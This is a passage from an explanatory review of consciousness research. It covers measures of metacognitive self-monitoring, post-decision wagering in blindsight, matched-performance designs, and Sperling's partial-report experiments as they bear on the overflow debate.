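The most obvious way to measure self-monitoring is to correlate confidence with accuracy over trials. Memory researchers have long used a version called gamma. But these correlations depend on bias. In the example, the ordinary correlation is 0.27 for A and 0.24 for C, so A appears to be the better self-monitor even though they differ only in how readily they say they are sure. If a modest person rates every answer "low", no correlation can be computed, however well they can privately tell their right answers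 from their wrong ones.

Another approach is to apply the formula for d′ to confidence, counting high confidence as a hit after a right answer and as a false alarm after a wrong one. But this gives 0.79 for A and 0.71 for C. The formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width, but they are pieces cut from the original curves at the criterion.

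The *area under the second-order curve* avoids that assumption. With a scale from 1 to 4, the researcher first counts only ratings of 4 as high confidence, then 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and 4. For each cutoff, the researcher plots the share of right answers given with high confidence against the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The points form a curve, and the area under it is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. A and C would be two points on the same curve, and B would be on the diagonal. The measure corrects for bias but not for task performance, so researchers who use it often adjust the difficulty until everyone is about equally accurate.

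Fleming's **hierarchical estimation** addresses the problem that patients and people in brain scanners often complete few trials. Someone may have no highly confident errors, and the usual remedy of adding a small number to the empty cell can distort the result. Researchers also tend to calculate one score for each person and then treat all the scores as equally reliable. The hierarchical method estimates the group and its members together, so people with sparse data have less influence on the group result. However, each person's score depends partly on everyone else's, which makes the method better for comparing groups than for assessing a single patient.

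With **post-decision wagers**, people answer and then bet a small or a large sum on being right instead of rating their confidence. This gives them a reason to use what they know and doesn't require them to interpret a word like "confident". However, wagers have their own bias, because someone who hates losing money may bet low even when sure. Wagers may still reveal more than ratings do. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, a 2025 paper on judgements that people make before doing a task, reports that metacognitive efficiency was higher when people expressed those judgements through bets than when they stated them.

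### How good are the measures?

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that their measures of metacognition worked. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them on six large existing datasets, all from perceptual tasks with two possible answers.

He first checked whether each measure responds to worse self-monitoring. In a small share of the trials, he lowered the confidence rating by one point after correct answers and raised it by one point after errors. In one data set, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. All 17 measures fell in the same way.

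He then looked at what else affects the scores. The table gives his results for five of the measures. The first two columns are effect sizes, which would ideally be zero. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The other two are reliabilities, which would ideally be 1. The difference score is meta-d′ minus d′. Meta-noise comes from a model of how noise enters confidence, and a higher value means worse self-monitoring.

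| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Split-half reliability (100 trials) | Test-retest reliability (400 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Area under the second-order curve | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Difference score | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

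Measures that ignore task performance rise steeply when the task gets easier. Dividing by d′ removes most of this effect, while subtracting d′ overcorrects. The M-ratio also rises a little when people are more confident overall, so real people who resemble A and C may get slightly different scores. A preference for one of the two answers seems to matter little, but the only data on this came from ten people.

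*Split-half reliability* compares a person's score on odd-numbered trials with their score on even-numbered ones. It was high for every measure when there were at least 100 trials, with an average correlation of 0.86. With 50 trials, the average was 0.42. *Test-retest reliability* compares a person's scores on different days, and it was low for most measures. For the M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and 0.42 with 400. For average confidence, it was always above 0.86. So people's average confidence is consistent from day to day, but how well their confidence tracks their accuracy is much less consistent.

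The measures with the best test-retest reliability also depend most on task performance, and d′ had a reliability of 0.84. They may therefore be reliable largely because they partly measure how well people see. The test-retest figures come from one group of 70 people tested online over six days, so they need replication, but Rahnev notes that a smaller study of the M-ratio also found low reliability.

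Reliability also depends on how hard the task is. In simulations in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the reliability of the M-ratio was about 0.4 when people were right 60% of the time and about 0.8 when they were right 80% of the time, with 400 to 600 trials in both cases. One reason is that the M-ratio divides by d′, which is close to zero in a very hard task, so small errors in d′ change the result a lot.

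Rahnev found no measure clearly better than the M-ratio and still recommends it as the default. He advises using fairly easy tasks with a single difficulty level, because mixing easy and hard trials inflates the scores. For comparing individuals, he recommends at least 400 trials per person. He also warns against assuming a ratio below 1 shows that the brain lost evidence between the answer and the rating, which is how Fleming and Lau interpret it.

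This is a problem when describing a particular person as good or bad at self-monitoring. It matters less in experiments that test the same people under two conditions, which need precise scores but not large, stable differences between people.

### Does the ability carry over between tasks?

If self-monitoring is a single ability, people who are good at judging their own eyesight should also be good at judging their own memory. An early study of two visual tasks gave some support to the single-ability view. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, asked 18 people to spot a patch of stripes that differed from the others, in contrast in one task and in orientation in the other. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone near 71% correct. People's performance on the two tasks was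 almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but their metacognitive scores correlated at 0.71. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.88, and because both tasks were visual, the study did not test whether the ability extends to memory.

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults on memory for word pairs, general knowledge, comparing numbers of dots, and mentally manipulating letters and digits. The "g factor" in the title is the general ability that some psychologists believe lies behind all intelligence tests. With hierarchical estimation, the six correlations between tasks in metacognitive efficiency ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five were clearly above zero. With an ordinary M-ratio for each person, the highest correlation was 0.25 and only two were statistically significant.

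The difference is large enough to matter. Each task had only 40 trials, and the team's simulations suggest that the hierarchical method estimates the true correlations more accurately with so few trials. But the team had planned to use the area under the second-order curve and switched to the hierarchical method after collecting the data. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a 2026 pilot study, reports that a reanalysis of the data found missing confidence ratings and many people scoring near the maximum. It concludes that the evidence for a general factor is weaker than it looked.

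Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. They found that up to 15–20% of the variation in people's metacognition was shared across vision, memory for events and general knowledge, and they take this as broad support for a single general ability, or g factor. Oddly, the weakest correlation was between two general-knowledge quizzes of the same format and difficulty, one on nutrition and the other on global economics. If there were a single general ability, one would expect two quizzes to have at least as much in common as a quiz and a visual task. Lund and colleagues suggest that people have different expectations about how much they know in each subject.

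*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* combines three studies from Denmark and Poland, with 10 tasks and between 253 and 547 participants. It reports that metacognition generalizes only weakly across tasks, with one component for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. That would fit the results from the patients with prefrontal damage, whose confidence was unreliable for dots but normal for words.

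Low reliability makes all of these correlations hard to interpret. If two tasks drew on exactly the same ability, but people did them on different days and each M-ratio had a test-retest reliability of 0.42, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.42. Some of the studies that found no relation between tasks may therefore have had too much noise to detect one. A correlation between tasks might also reflect something other than self-monitoring. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the shared ability could be recognising when a question is hard, which is easier in some tasks than in others.

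Metacognitive bias carries over between tasks more consistently. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* reports that people who were more confident in a perceptual task also tended to be more confident in a memory task, with accuracy kept near 72% in both. There is good evidence that some people are generally more confident than others, but weaker evidence that some are generally better at knowing when they are right.

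### Beyond simple tasks

Nearly all this research uses simple pictures and a choice between two answers. Shekhar, Cleeremans and Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence in naturalistic decision making*, instead showed people 195 clips from 30 films and asked questions such as what colour an object was or what a character was feeling. People typed their answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were slightly underconfident, with an average rating of 75 and an accuracy of 81%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.5, whereas in standard two-choice tasks it rarely exceeds 0.3.

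People may be better at monitoring themselves in situations that resemble everyday life. But the questions presumably varied in difficulty, which raises this kind of score, so the comparison with standard tasks is not quite fair. Confidence also changed with factors that had no detectable effect on accuracy, such as how many people were in the scene and how many clips from the same film the participant had already watched. This supports Koriat's view that people estimate their own reliability from clues, some of which mislead them.

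### Scores and experience

These measures leave out how things look to the observer. The calculation for A, B and C used only the number of right and wrong answers and how many of each were given with high confidence. Someone who saw the lines vividly could produce the same table, and so get the same M-ratio, as someone who had only a reliable hunch about them. B's score of 0 doesn't imply that B saw nothing, because B may have had a clear impression of every line but no idea which impressions to trust.

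A 2025 paper, *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, also provides some evidence that confidence and experience can diverge. An M-ratio can therefore show that a person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, but researchers need a separate argument, or a direct question about how clearly the person saw the line, to treat that confidence as a guide to experience.

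## Does confidence show what a person experiences?

G.Y. could often guess correctly about things he said he could not see. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey published an experiment in which he bet on those guesses. A faint pattern appeared in his blind field on some trials. On each trial he said whether it had appeared, then staked either 1 or 2 on being right. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the higher stake after only 48% of his correct answers.

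Someone who is right 70% of the time wins an average of 0.8 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2) on a bet of 2 and 0.4 on a bet of 1, so G.Y. should have bet high every time. Persaud's team concluded that he was not aware that his answers were correct, and proposed **post-decision wagering** as an objective measure of awareness. In *Betting on Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch welcomed it as subtler than making people examine their own consciousness, which may disturb what is being measured.

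Persaud (2009) adds in *Post-decision wagering* that betting avoids questions altogether, and that the way people are questioned can change how much awareness they seem to have. He cites a 1911 description of an amnesic patient who pulled her hand away from a doctor who had once pricked it with a hidden pin. She denied remembering the pinprick, but when the doctor kept asking why she had moved, she said that you never know who might have a pin in his hand.

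### Why else would someone bet low?

Most people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it, which economists call *loss aversion*. Suppose a loss weighs s times as much as an equal gain, and someone thinks the chance of being right is p. The higher stake is then more attractive only if:

p > s / (1 + s)

Someone who weighs losses and gains equally has an s of 1 and will bet high whenever the chance of being right is above a half. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated s for 13 people. It averaged 2.74, which puts the threshold at about 73% (leaving out a further part of their model, in which each extra pound matters a little less). So a person with average loss aversion who knew that 70% of his guesses were right, but could not tell which ones, would bet low every time.

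Fleming and Dolan also showed the effect directly. Their participants decided whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, and then bet either 50p or a larger sum of £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. The larger the sum, the less often people staked it after a correct answer, although their d′ stayed the same. If betting measured awareness, raising the stakes would have made people less aware of the words. When the words were hardest to see, higher stakes also made the bets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

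Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth avoided the problem by letting people bet either on their own answer or on a random draw, with nothing to lose. Loss aversion did not affect these choices. People who preferred the random draw still answered better than chance, which suggests they knew more than they realised. But the task was to learn rules about strings of letters, so the result is not evidence about vision.

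Colin Clifford and two co-workers raised a different objection. They built a signal detection model in which the same evidence drives both the answer and the bet, and it reproduced G.Y.'s results. Persaud replies that G.Y. must then have used the evidence well when answering and poorly when betting, and that this is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. The reply is weak because loss aversion could also explain this. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) adds that the original statistical test could not allow for a partial link between bets and accuracy.

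A later study of G.Y. is better evidence. Persaud and colleagues adjusted the stimuli until he was equally accurate in his blind and healthy fields, but his bets still matched his accuracy less closely in the blind field. He presumably disliked losing money equally in both, so loss aversion cannot easily explain the difference.

Some patients bet differently. In type 2 blindsight, patients feel that something is there but deny seeing it. According to *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2016), some are quite confident about their judgments, and may even bet as much on them as on equally difficult judgments about the healthy field. An experimenter who relied only on their bets would conclude that they could see.

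### Equally accurate, differently aware

The comparison between G.Y.'s two fields is an example of **matched performance**. People usually do better with stimuli they report seeing, so comparing seen with unseen stimuli also means comparing an easier task with a harder one. When accuracy is the same for both, a difference in ability cannot explain a difference in reported awareness.

Lau and Passingham used this method with healthy people in their 2006 paper *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. They flashed a shape and followed it with a second figure that fitted around its outline and made it harder to see. As the gap between the two grows, people first get worse at identifying the shape and then get better again, so they can be about equally accurate at two different gaps. In this experiment, those gaps were 33 and 100 milliseconds.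 Participants reported seeing the shape less often at the shorter gap, which Lau and Passingham called *relative blindsight*. In brain scans, part of the prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer gap.

Critics pointed out that the two displays look different. At 33 milliseconds the shape and the mask merge into one image, while at 100 milliseconds they appear one after the other, so participants may have been judging different things. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a method unaffected by response bias. The original experiment may therefore not have matched performance across the two conditions.

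Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy*, matched performance without a mask. Fifteen people saw a striped patch in visual noise for 33 milliseconds, said which way it tilted, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In one condition, the experimenters halved the contrast of both the stripes and the noise. This kept the ratio between the two contrasts the same, and how well people can tell the tilt depends mostly on that ratio. Confidence depends more on the strength of the stripes. As expected, people were less confident about the fainter patches, and the data favoured equal sensitivity (d′) over a difference by about nine to one.

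The team then asked whether confidence helps people remember. Participants saw one or three patches, waited seven seconds, and said whether a new patch matched the old one in the same place. With one patch, their d′ was 1.32 for the strong stripes and 1.33 for the faint ones. With three, the data also favoured no difference, but only by two to one.

If confidence reflects awareness, this is evidence against the view, suggested by global workspace theory, that clearer awareness gets more information into working memory. However, participants also rated their confidence during the memory task, and the strength of the stripes no longer reliably affected those ratings. Awareness of the patches may therefore not have differed during that task. The experiment also does not show that people can remember what they never consciously saw. Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*,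 think this is possible in principle but not established by existing experiments.

### Is matching a mistake?

The philosopher Matthias Michel thinks researchers need to match performance much more often, according to *Consciousness doesn't do that* (Grilo, 2026), an AI-written summary, approved by Michel, of his paper of the same name. He criticises experiments that make a stimulus unconscious, find that people can no longer do something with it, and infer that the ability requires consciousness. The usual ways of hiding a stimulus, such as masking it, also weaken what he calls *signal strength*, meaning how well the person can discriminate it. The weak signal alone could explain the failure.

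Michel also thinks that harder tasks need stronger signals. He says he could match an Olympic weightlifter if they were both lifting 20 grams. Similarly, a degraded signal may be enough for an easy task but too weak for a hard one, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that only the hard task needs consciousness.

He thinks two abilities may pass a fairer test. One is metacognition, because G.Y.'s bets were worse in his blind field even at matched accuracy. The other is overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule. When G.Y. had to say where a stimulus was *not*, he did worse than chance in his blind field, and worse still as the contrast increased, so a weak signal cannot explain his errors.

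In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts that signal strength is a factor separate from consciousness that researchers should hold constant, just as it would be silly to study the advantages of being tall while controlling for bone length. Michel replies that consciousness and signal strength dissociate in blindsight, so they cannot be the same thing.

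Schwitzgebel points out that height, too, can change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning because the tissue in their spines compresses during the day. Comparing the same people's success at basketball in the morning and the evening would hold bone length constant, but it would be a terrible way to find out whether height matters. Signal strength may be a component of consciousness, as bone length is of height. On global workspace theory, for example, being conscious of something includes having it available for judgements, and discriminating is one kind of judgement. Using matched performance as evidence against that theory would then be circular, because the method works only if the theory is false.

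Michel answered in the comments that nobody would study consciousness by giving participants glasses that blurred everything beyond recognition, because this would compare conscious vision with no useful vision at all. He thinks masking often does much the same, and he asks anyone who agrees that the glasses would confound a study to say at what point the confound disappears. He also rejects the idea that people can discriminate things only through the global workspace, since that would make unconscious discrimination impossible.

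Hakwan Lau added that a patient who denies seeing anything but gets 80 to 90% of answers right is not like someone who shrinks by a centimetre. He also thought everyone had agreed that they were discussing phenomenal consciousness, which Block had defined as distinct from such abilities. Schwitzgebel replied that phenomenal consciousness and these abilities might be distinct concepts and still always occur together in nature.

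Schwitzgebel and Michel disagree little about practice, since Schwitzgebel accepts nearly all of Michel's weaker claim, that the unconscious condition must leave people with a usable signal. How far researchers should go beyond that depends on which sense of "consciousness" they are studying. Those studying access should worry that matching removes part of it. Matching makes sense for studying experience, but researchers still need a way to tell which condition contains more of it, so they must again decide whether to rely on confidence or on reports of seeing.

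### Confidence without seeing

Four sets of experiments with healthy people appear to separate self-monitoring from something else, though not always from experience.

Rausch and Zehetleitner showed 20 people a small shape filled with horizontal or vertical stripes for a fifth of a second. The contrast varied from zero, where there was nothing to see, to 6.9%. On every trial, participants said which way the stripes ran, then used a joystick to rate how clearly they had seen them and how confident they were in their answer. Half of the participants rated confidence before clarity.

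| | Visibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating with no stripes (% of scale) | 13.6 | 25.3 |
| Average rating at highest contrast (% of scale) | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| How well ratings tracked accuracy (meta-d′; task d′ was 1.1) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Correlation with contrast, right answers | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with contrast, wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When people rated their confidence in the bottom quarter of the scale, they also rated visibility that low on 96% of trials. But when they rated visibility in the bottom quarter, they rated confidence that low on only 62%. So people were often fairly sure of an answer about stripes they said they had hardly seen, while the reverse was rare.

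Some of this gap comes from how people use the two scales, since they rated their confidence higher even when there were no stripes. But scale use can't explain all of it, because confidence also tracked accuracy much better than reported clarity did. When people got the answer wrong, they still reported seeing higher-contrast stripes more clearly, but were hardly any more confident. Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that people can be aware of some features of a stimulus and not others. Someone might notice its brightness without noticing which way the stripes run, or the reverse.

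The experiment separates confidence from *reported* visibility. It does not show that anyone was confident without any experience, because a mark in the bottom quarter of a scale from "unclear" to "clear" might mean a faint impression. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment the paper cites, in which magnetic pulses to the back of the brain, about a tenth of a second after the stimulus, suppressed people's reports of seeing it. People could still judge its colour or orientation quite accurately, and their confidence closely followed their performance. But this experiment also relies on people's own reports as evidence that they saw nothing.

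In 2015, Jachs and colleagues reported three experiments in which people judged the orientation of a striped patch, then rated how well they had seen it and how confident they were. Orientation judgements were far better at higher levels of reported awareness, but metacognitive sensitivity improved much less. If the answer and the confidence rating drew on the same evidence, as standard signal detection models assume, the two measures should have changed together.

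This is a good reason to doubt those models, but again it separates metacognition only from reported experience. Jachs's team sorted trials by how participants rated their own awareness. If people sometimes gave the lowest rating to a patch they had faintly seen, those trials would make monitoring seem to survive without awareness.

In a 2013 study by Charles and colleagues, people decided as quickly as they could whether a masked digit was larger or smaller than five. They then said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made a mistake. Even when they reported not seeing it, they detected their own errors better than chance. The experimenters also recorded a brain signal that normally appears about 100 milliseconds after a mistake, and found it only when people had seen the digit. They proposed that the brain detects errors through both a conscious process that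 evaluates each response and an unconscious one that produces a rough statistical estimate.

This result comes closest to showing self-monitoring without experience, because the seen and unseen trials differed in a brain signal as well as in what people said. But the absence of the signal doesn't show that people had no experience of the digit. The signal might appear only when people see a digit clearly, and a faint impression could let them sense an error without producing the signal.

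In a 2014 study, Scott, Dienes and colleagues looked for insight in people who performed no better than chance. They had 450 people memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed the same rules and rate their confidence. They used some of each person's answers to identify people performing at chance. On the rest of their answers, these people were still no better than chance, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers called this *blind insight*.

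Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, warn that when researchers select people for a low score, some of those selected only had bad luck and are likely to do better next time. Scott's team checked for this by testing accuracy again on the answers they had not used for the selection.

Blind insight separates metacognition from first-order performance but not from experience. Participants could see the letters clearly, and nobody asked them what judging the letters was like. Still, the finding creates a problem for using confidence as a sign of awareness. If confidence can be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones even when accuracy is at chance, it must sometimes depend on information that had no influence on the answer, and that information might be unconscious.

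### Asking people what they saw

The alternative to confidence is to ask people how clearly they saw something. The best-known scale for this is the **Perceptual Awareness Scale**, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard published in 2004. They asked participants in an experiment to develop their own categories, and most of them ended up with four:

1. No experience.
2. A brief glimpse, meaning a feeling that something appeared, without any content.
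3. An almost clear experience.
4. A clear experience.

The second level matters most because people who can only answer "seen" or "not seen" may say "not seen" when they had a faint impression, and researchers will mistake this for unconscious perception. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients use graded scales like this one, and that several reported cases of unconscious perception in healthy people have not held up under measures that allow for partial awareness. This kind of evidence supports Phillips's view, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, that blindsight patients see consciously but poorly. The "unseen" trials in an experiment like Charles's would also be more convincing with a graded scale.

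However, Rausch and Zehetleitner think this second level mixes visual experience with a feeling that something was there, without any content. Such a feeling is not a visual experience in the ordinary sense, and it is similar to what type 2 blindsight patients describe. Participants' descriptions of the third and fourth levels also included confidence about the answer. A scale meant to replace confidence ratings may therefore partly measure confidence.

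Researchers have also compared the scales directly, with mixed results. Sandberg (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, tested the Perceptual Awareness Scale against confidence ratings and wagers. People were more willing to report a faint experience on the awareness scale than to express any confidence, and their awareness ratings predicted accuracy better. Rausch and Zehetleitner, using their own visibility scale, found both results reversed. In a third study, which used masked faces, the better scale depended on whether people gave the rating before or after their answer.

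Morales and Lau, in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, explain that direct reports of experience are hard to standardise because people have to decide for themselves what counts as seeing. One person may call a vague sense that something was on the screen "no experience", while another calls it "a brief glimpse". Someone might even say that they see darkness when their eyes are closed. A confidence question such as "How likely is it that your answer was right?" means the same thing whether the task involves dots, faces or words. Experimenters can also give people feedback on their confidence ratings and train animals to make them. Morales and Lau say that one of their reasons for using confidence is strategic, because research on metacognition has better models and more secure funding than research on visibility.

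### Rosenthal's case against confidence

Researchers could accept all of those advantages and still think that confidence measures the wrong thing. In 2019 David Rosenthal argued that it does, and that there is little reason to prefer it to asking people what they are aware of. His main examples are cases in which confidence and experience come apart:

- **Experience without confidence.** We consciously see things at the edge of our vision without being at all sure what they are.
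- **Confidence without experience.** Patients with type 2 blindsight can be confident about a stimulus while denying that they see it. Rosenthal thinks their awareness is a kind of thought, not perception.

Rosenthal also cites a study in which brain activity related to confidence faded sooner than activity related to reported awareness. Morales and Lau reply that the experimenters asked participants an unusual question, namely how confident they were in their report of having seen the stimulus. The experimenters also did not match performance between the aware and unaware trials.

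For peripheral vision, Morales and Lau distinguish being sure that something is there from being sure what it is. People tend to report that they detect things in the periphery, and they are likely to be confident about it. If we ask whether an object is present, confidence and experience match again.

Matching the confidence question to the experience researchers care about works, but the closer the match, the more the question resembles the visibility rating it was supposed to improve on. For example, "How sure are you that something was there?" is much closer to "Did you see anything?" than "How sure are you that the lines tilted left?" is.

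They reply that in type 2 blindsight, a patient's experience could be abnormal but still visual, since it would presumably go away if the patient closed their eyes. If it is not visual, the patient may still be basing their confidence on a conscious feeling of some kind. This keeps a general link between confidence and consciousness, but it weakens confidence as a test of *seeing*, which is what most of these experiments study.

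Morales and Lau give a clearer example against their own side. Suppose people know that 70% of the stimuli in an experiment are As and the rest are Bs. One of them could close their eyes, answer "A" every time and be fairly confident, without having seen anything. Morales and Lau conclude that confidence is not the same as consciousness, and that it tracks experience only to the extent that researchers can rule out sources of confidence other than perception.

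Michel's approach in *Confidence in consciousness research* can deal with this version of the example. He rejects the "naive view" that high confidence on a trial means the person saw the stimulus and low confidence means they did not. People sometimes press the wrong button, and some are more self-assured than others. Michel says that if an experimenter paid him $100 each time he answered "guess", he would always answer "guess", but this would not make his perception unconscious. He recommends measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong answers over many trials. The person with closed eyes would be equally confident in right and wrong answers, and so would show no insight.

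But suppose, in a harder version of the example, that a notice before 100 trials says 90% of the stimuli will be As, and a notice before another 100 says 50% will be. With her eyes closed, she answers "A" every time, and is highly confident only after the first notice. She gets 90 answers right and 10 wrong with high confidence, then 50 right and 50 wrong with low confidence. So she is highly confident in 64% of her right answers and only 17% of her wrong ones, which looks like excellent self-monitoring.

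An experimenter could still catch her, because someone who always says "A" has a d′ of zero. It would be harder to catch someone who used both the notices and a poor view of the stimuli. Most experimenters avoid this problem by showing each stimulus equally often and giving no hints, but they cannot control every clue people might use, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

Michel defines unconscious perception as being sensitive to a feature while feeling as though one is not. His main claim is that people who can identify a stimulus but have no idea that they can probably did not consciously see the feature they used. He thinks testing for unconscious perception this way is valid, and accurate enough for most purposes. The method is most convincing in cases like G.Y.'s, where the patient's own reports agree with it. When confidence and reports disagree, as in Rausch and Zehetleitner's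 experiment, confidence is the better guide to whether a person's answers are right, but it would be odd for it to count for more than people's reports of how clearly they saw the stripes.

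## Is there experience that a person cannot report or use?

Confidence ratings and visibility ratings are both reports, so neither can reveal an experience that a person can't report. Block thinks that people experience more at any moment than they can access or report, a claim known as **overflow**. In his everyday example, you notice at noon a drill that has been running for some time, but this example depends on what you remember of the time before noon. George Sperling's experiment with letters provides better evidence.

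### Sperling's letters

People who glimpse a display of many letters can name only four or five of them. Yet Sperling (1960) observes in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* that they "enigmatically insist that they have seen more than they can remember". Asking them what they saw does not show whether they are right, because they may forget some letters while writing down the others. Sperling took his solution from school examinations, where an examiner can estimate how much a student knows from a few questions if the student doesn't know the questions in advance.

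His five participants did the following:

1. They saw three rows of four letters and digits for a twentieth of a second.
2. As the display went off, they heard a tone. A high tone meant the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row.
3. They wrote down that row only, guessing where they were unsure.

The tone came after the display, so participants could not know which row to look at. They got about three of the four symbols in the row they were asked to report. Sperling inferred that they could have done as well on either of the other rows, and therefore that about nine of the 12 symbols had been available to them. He then varied the timing of the tone.

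| When the tone came | Requested symbols correct | Symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the display | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the display ended | 76% | 9.1 |
| One second after the display ended | 38% | 4.6 |
| No tone, report everything | 36% | 4.3 |

People briefly had about twice as much information as they could report, but they lost the surplus within a second. Psychologists call this short-lived store *iconic memory*. When people had to report everything, they named about as many letters after looking for 15 milliseconds as after 500.

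Later experiments found a surplus that lasts longer. In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme showed people a set of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and asked whether one had changed orientation. People are surprisingly bad at this, but they did better if a cue pointed to the relevant rectangle while the screen was grey, even near the end of the 1.6 seconds. A cue after the grey screen did not help.

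Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) concluded that visual memory has an intermediate stage, between the after-image of a display and the familiar memory for about four objects. This store is large but fragile. It survives a flash of light, but a new pattern in the same place wipes it out.

### From letters to overflow

Block's argument from these experiments goes roughly like this:

1. People say that they saw all the letters, and not just the four that they can name.
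2. The information was there, because they can report most of any row that the tone picks out.
3. So they are probably right that they experienced all or nearly all of the letters, each with its specific shape.
4. The global workspace holds only about four items.
5. So people experience more than they access.

The argument is compatible with a person being able to access any of the letters. According to *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, Block distinguishes two senses of "accessible". In the narrow sense, only what is in the workspace is accessible. In the broad sense, so is anything that could enter it. The uncued letters are accessible in the broad sense, because any four of the 12 letters could enter the workspace, though not all 12 at once.

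Berlinger and Eitam (2026) have since defended a similar view in *Rich Experience and Sparse Awareness*. They argue that experience arises early and in detail, and that people are aware of much less than they experience.

Sperling measured step 2, so it is secure, but step 3 is weaker because the visual system can hold information without the person experiencing it, as many researchers think happens in blindsight. Critics have offered several other accounts of what people experience when they say they saw all the letters.

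### Did they see letters or something like letters?

Sid Kouider and Vincent de Gardelle proposed that people have **partial awareness** of the uncued letters: they can access some features of a stimulus but not others. Someone might see that there are 12 letter-like shapes, and perhaps some of their strokes and curves, without seeing which letters they are. She would then sincerely say that she saw all the letters.

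In 2009 de Gardelle, Kouider and Jérôme Sackur repeated Sperling's task but included pseudo-letters, shapes that resemble letters, among the items people did not have to report. Participants still felt that they had seen only letters. If they had experienced every shape in detail, the false ones should have looked odd. The team concluded that people reconstruct letters from fragments and what they expect to see.

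Block can reply that people experienced the false letters in detail but could not notice anything wrong because they had no access to them. This reply is consistent, but it weakens step 1. If people can be wrong about whether they saw letters or nonsense, their impression of having seen all the letters is not very good evidence that they did.

Block also argues that a vague experience is not enough to explain the results, because a person who experienced only "some rectangles" could not say which way a particular one was tilted. But Ian Phillips suggested in 2011 that the tone may affect which letters people experience, even though it comes after them. In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to where a faint patch had been, up to 0.4 seconds after it vanished, made them more likely to report having seen it. If Sperling's tone works in the same way, people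 might never have experienced the other rows in detail, and step 3 does not follow from step 2.

In 2014, Zohar Bronfman and colleagues tried to avoid cues of this kind. People memorised letters from one row of a coloured display and could also judge how varied the colours were in the other rows, without remembering fewer letters. This suggests that they experienced colours outside the focus of their attention. But judging variety may require only a rough summary of the colours, without experiencing each one. People also had access to that summary, since they reported the variety.

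Higher-order theorists have another reason to resist overflow, because they think an experience depends on how the mind represents its own seeing. Brown (2014) defends such a theory against Block in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*. A higher-order theorist can say that the visual system held the details of every letter unconsciously, while the person was aware only of seeing a lot of letters.

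### Do people overestimate what they see?

Another possibility is **subjective inflation**, in which people think their vision is richer than the information behind it supports, especially at the edge of the visual field. The main evidence, summarised in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025), is that people report seeing things more readily, and often more confidently, in places they are not attending to, even when they are no more accurate.

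Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose an observer says "I saw a dot" whenever the evidence is above 1. In the centre of her vision, the evidence averages 0 with no dot and 1 with a faint dot, with a standard deviation of 1. At the edge, her vision is noisier, with a standard deviation of 2, so the experimenter uses a stronger dot that raises the average to 2. Her d′, which measures how well she can tell dots from blanks, is 1 in both places. But in the centre she reports 50% of the dots and also reports a dot on 16% of the blank trials, while at the edge the figures are 69% and 31%. She reports seeing more at the edge because she uses the same cut-off for noisier evidence.

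Comay and colleagues looked for inflation in memory for letters. They showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then asked them where a particular letter had been and how confident they were. The question came either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the letters vanished. A program varied the number of letters so that everyone was right about half the time.

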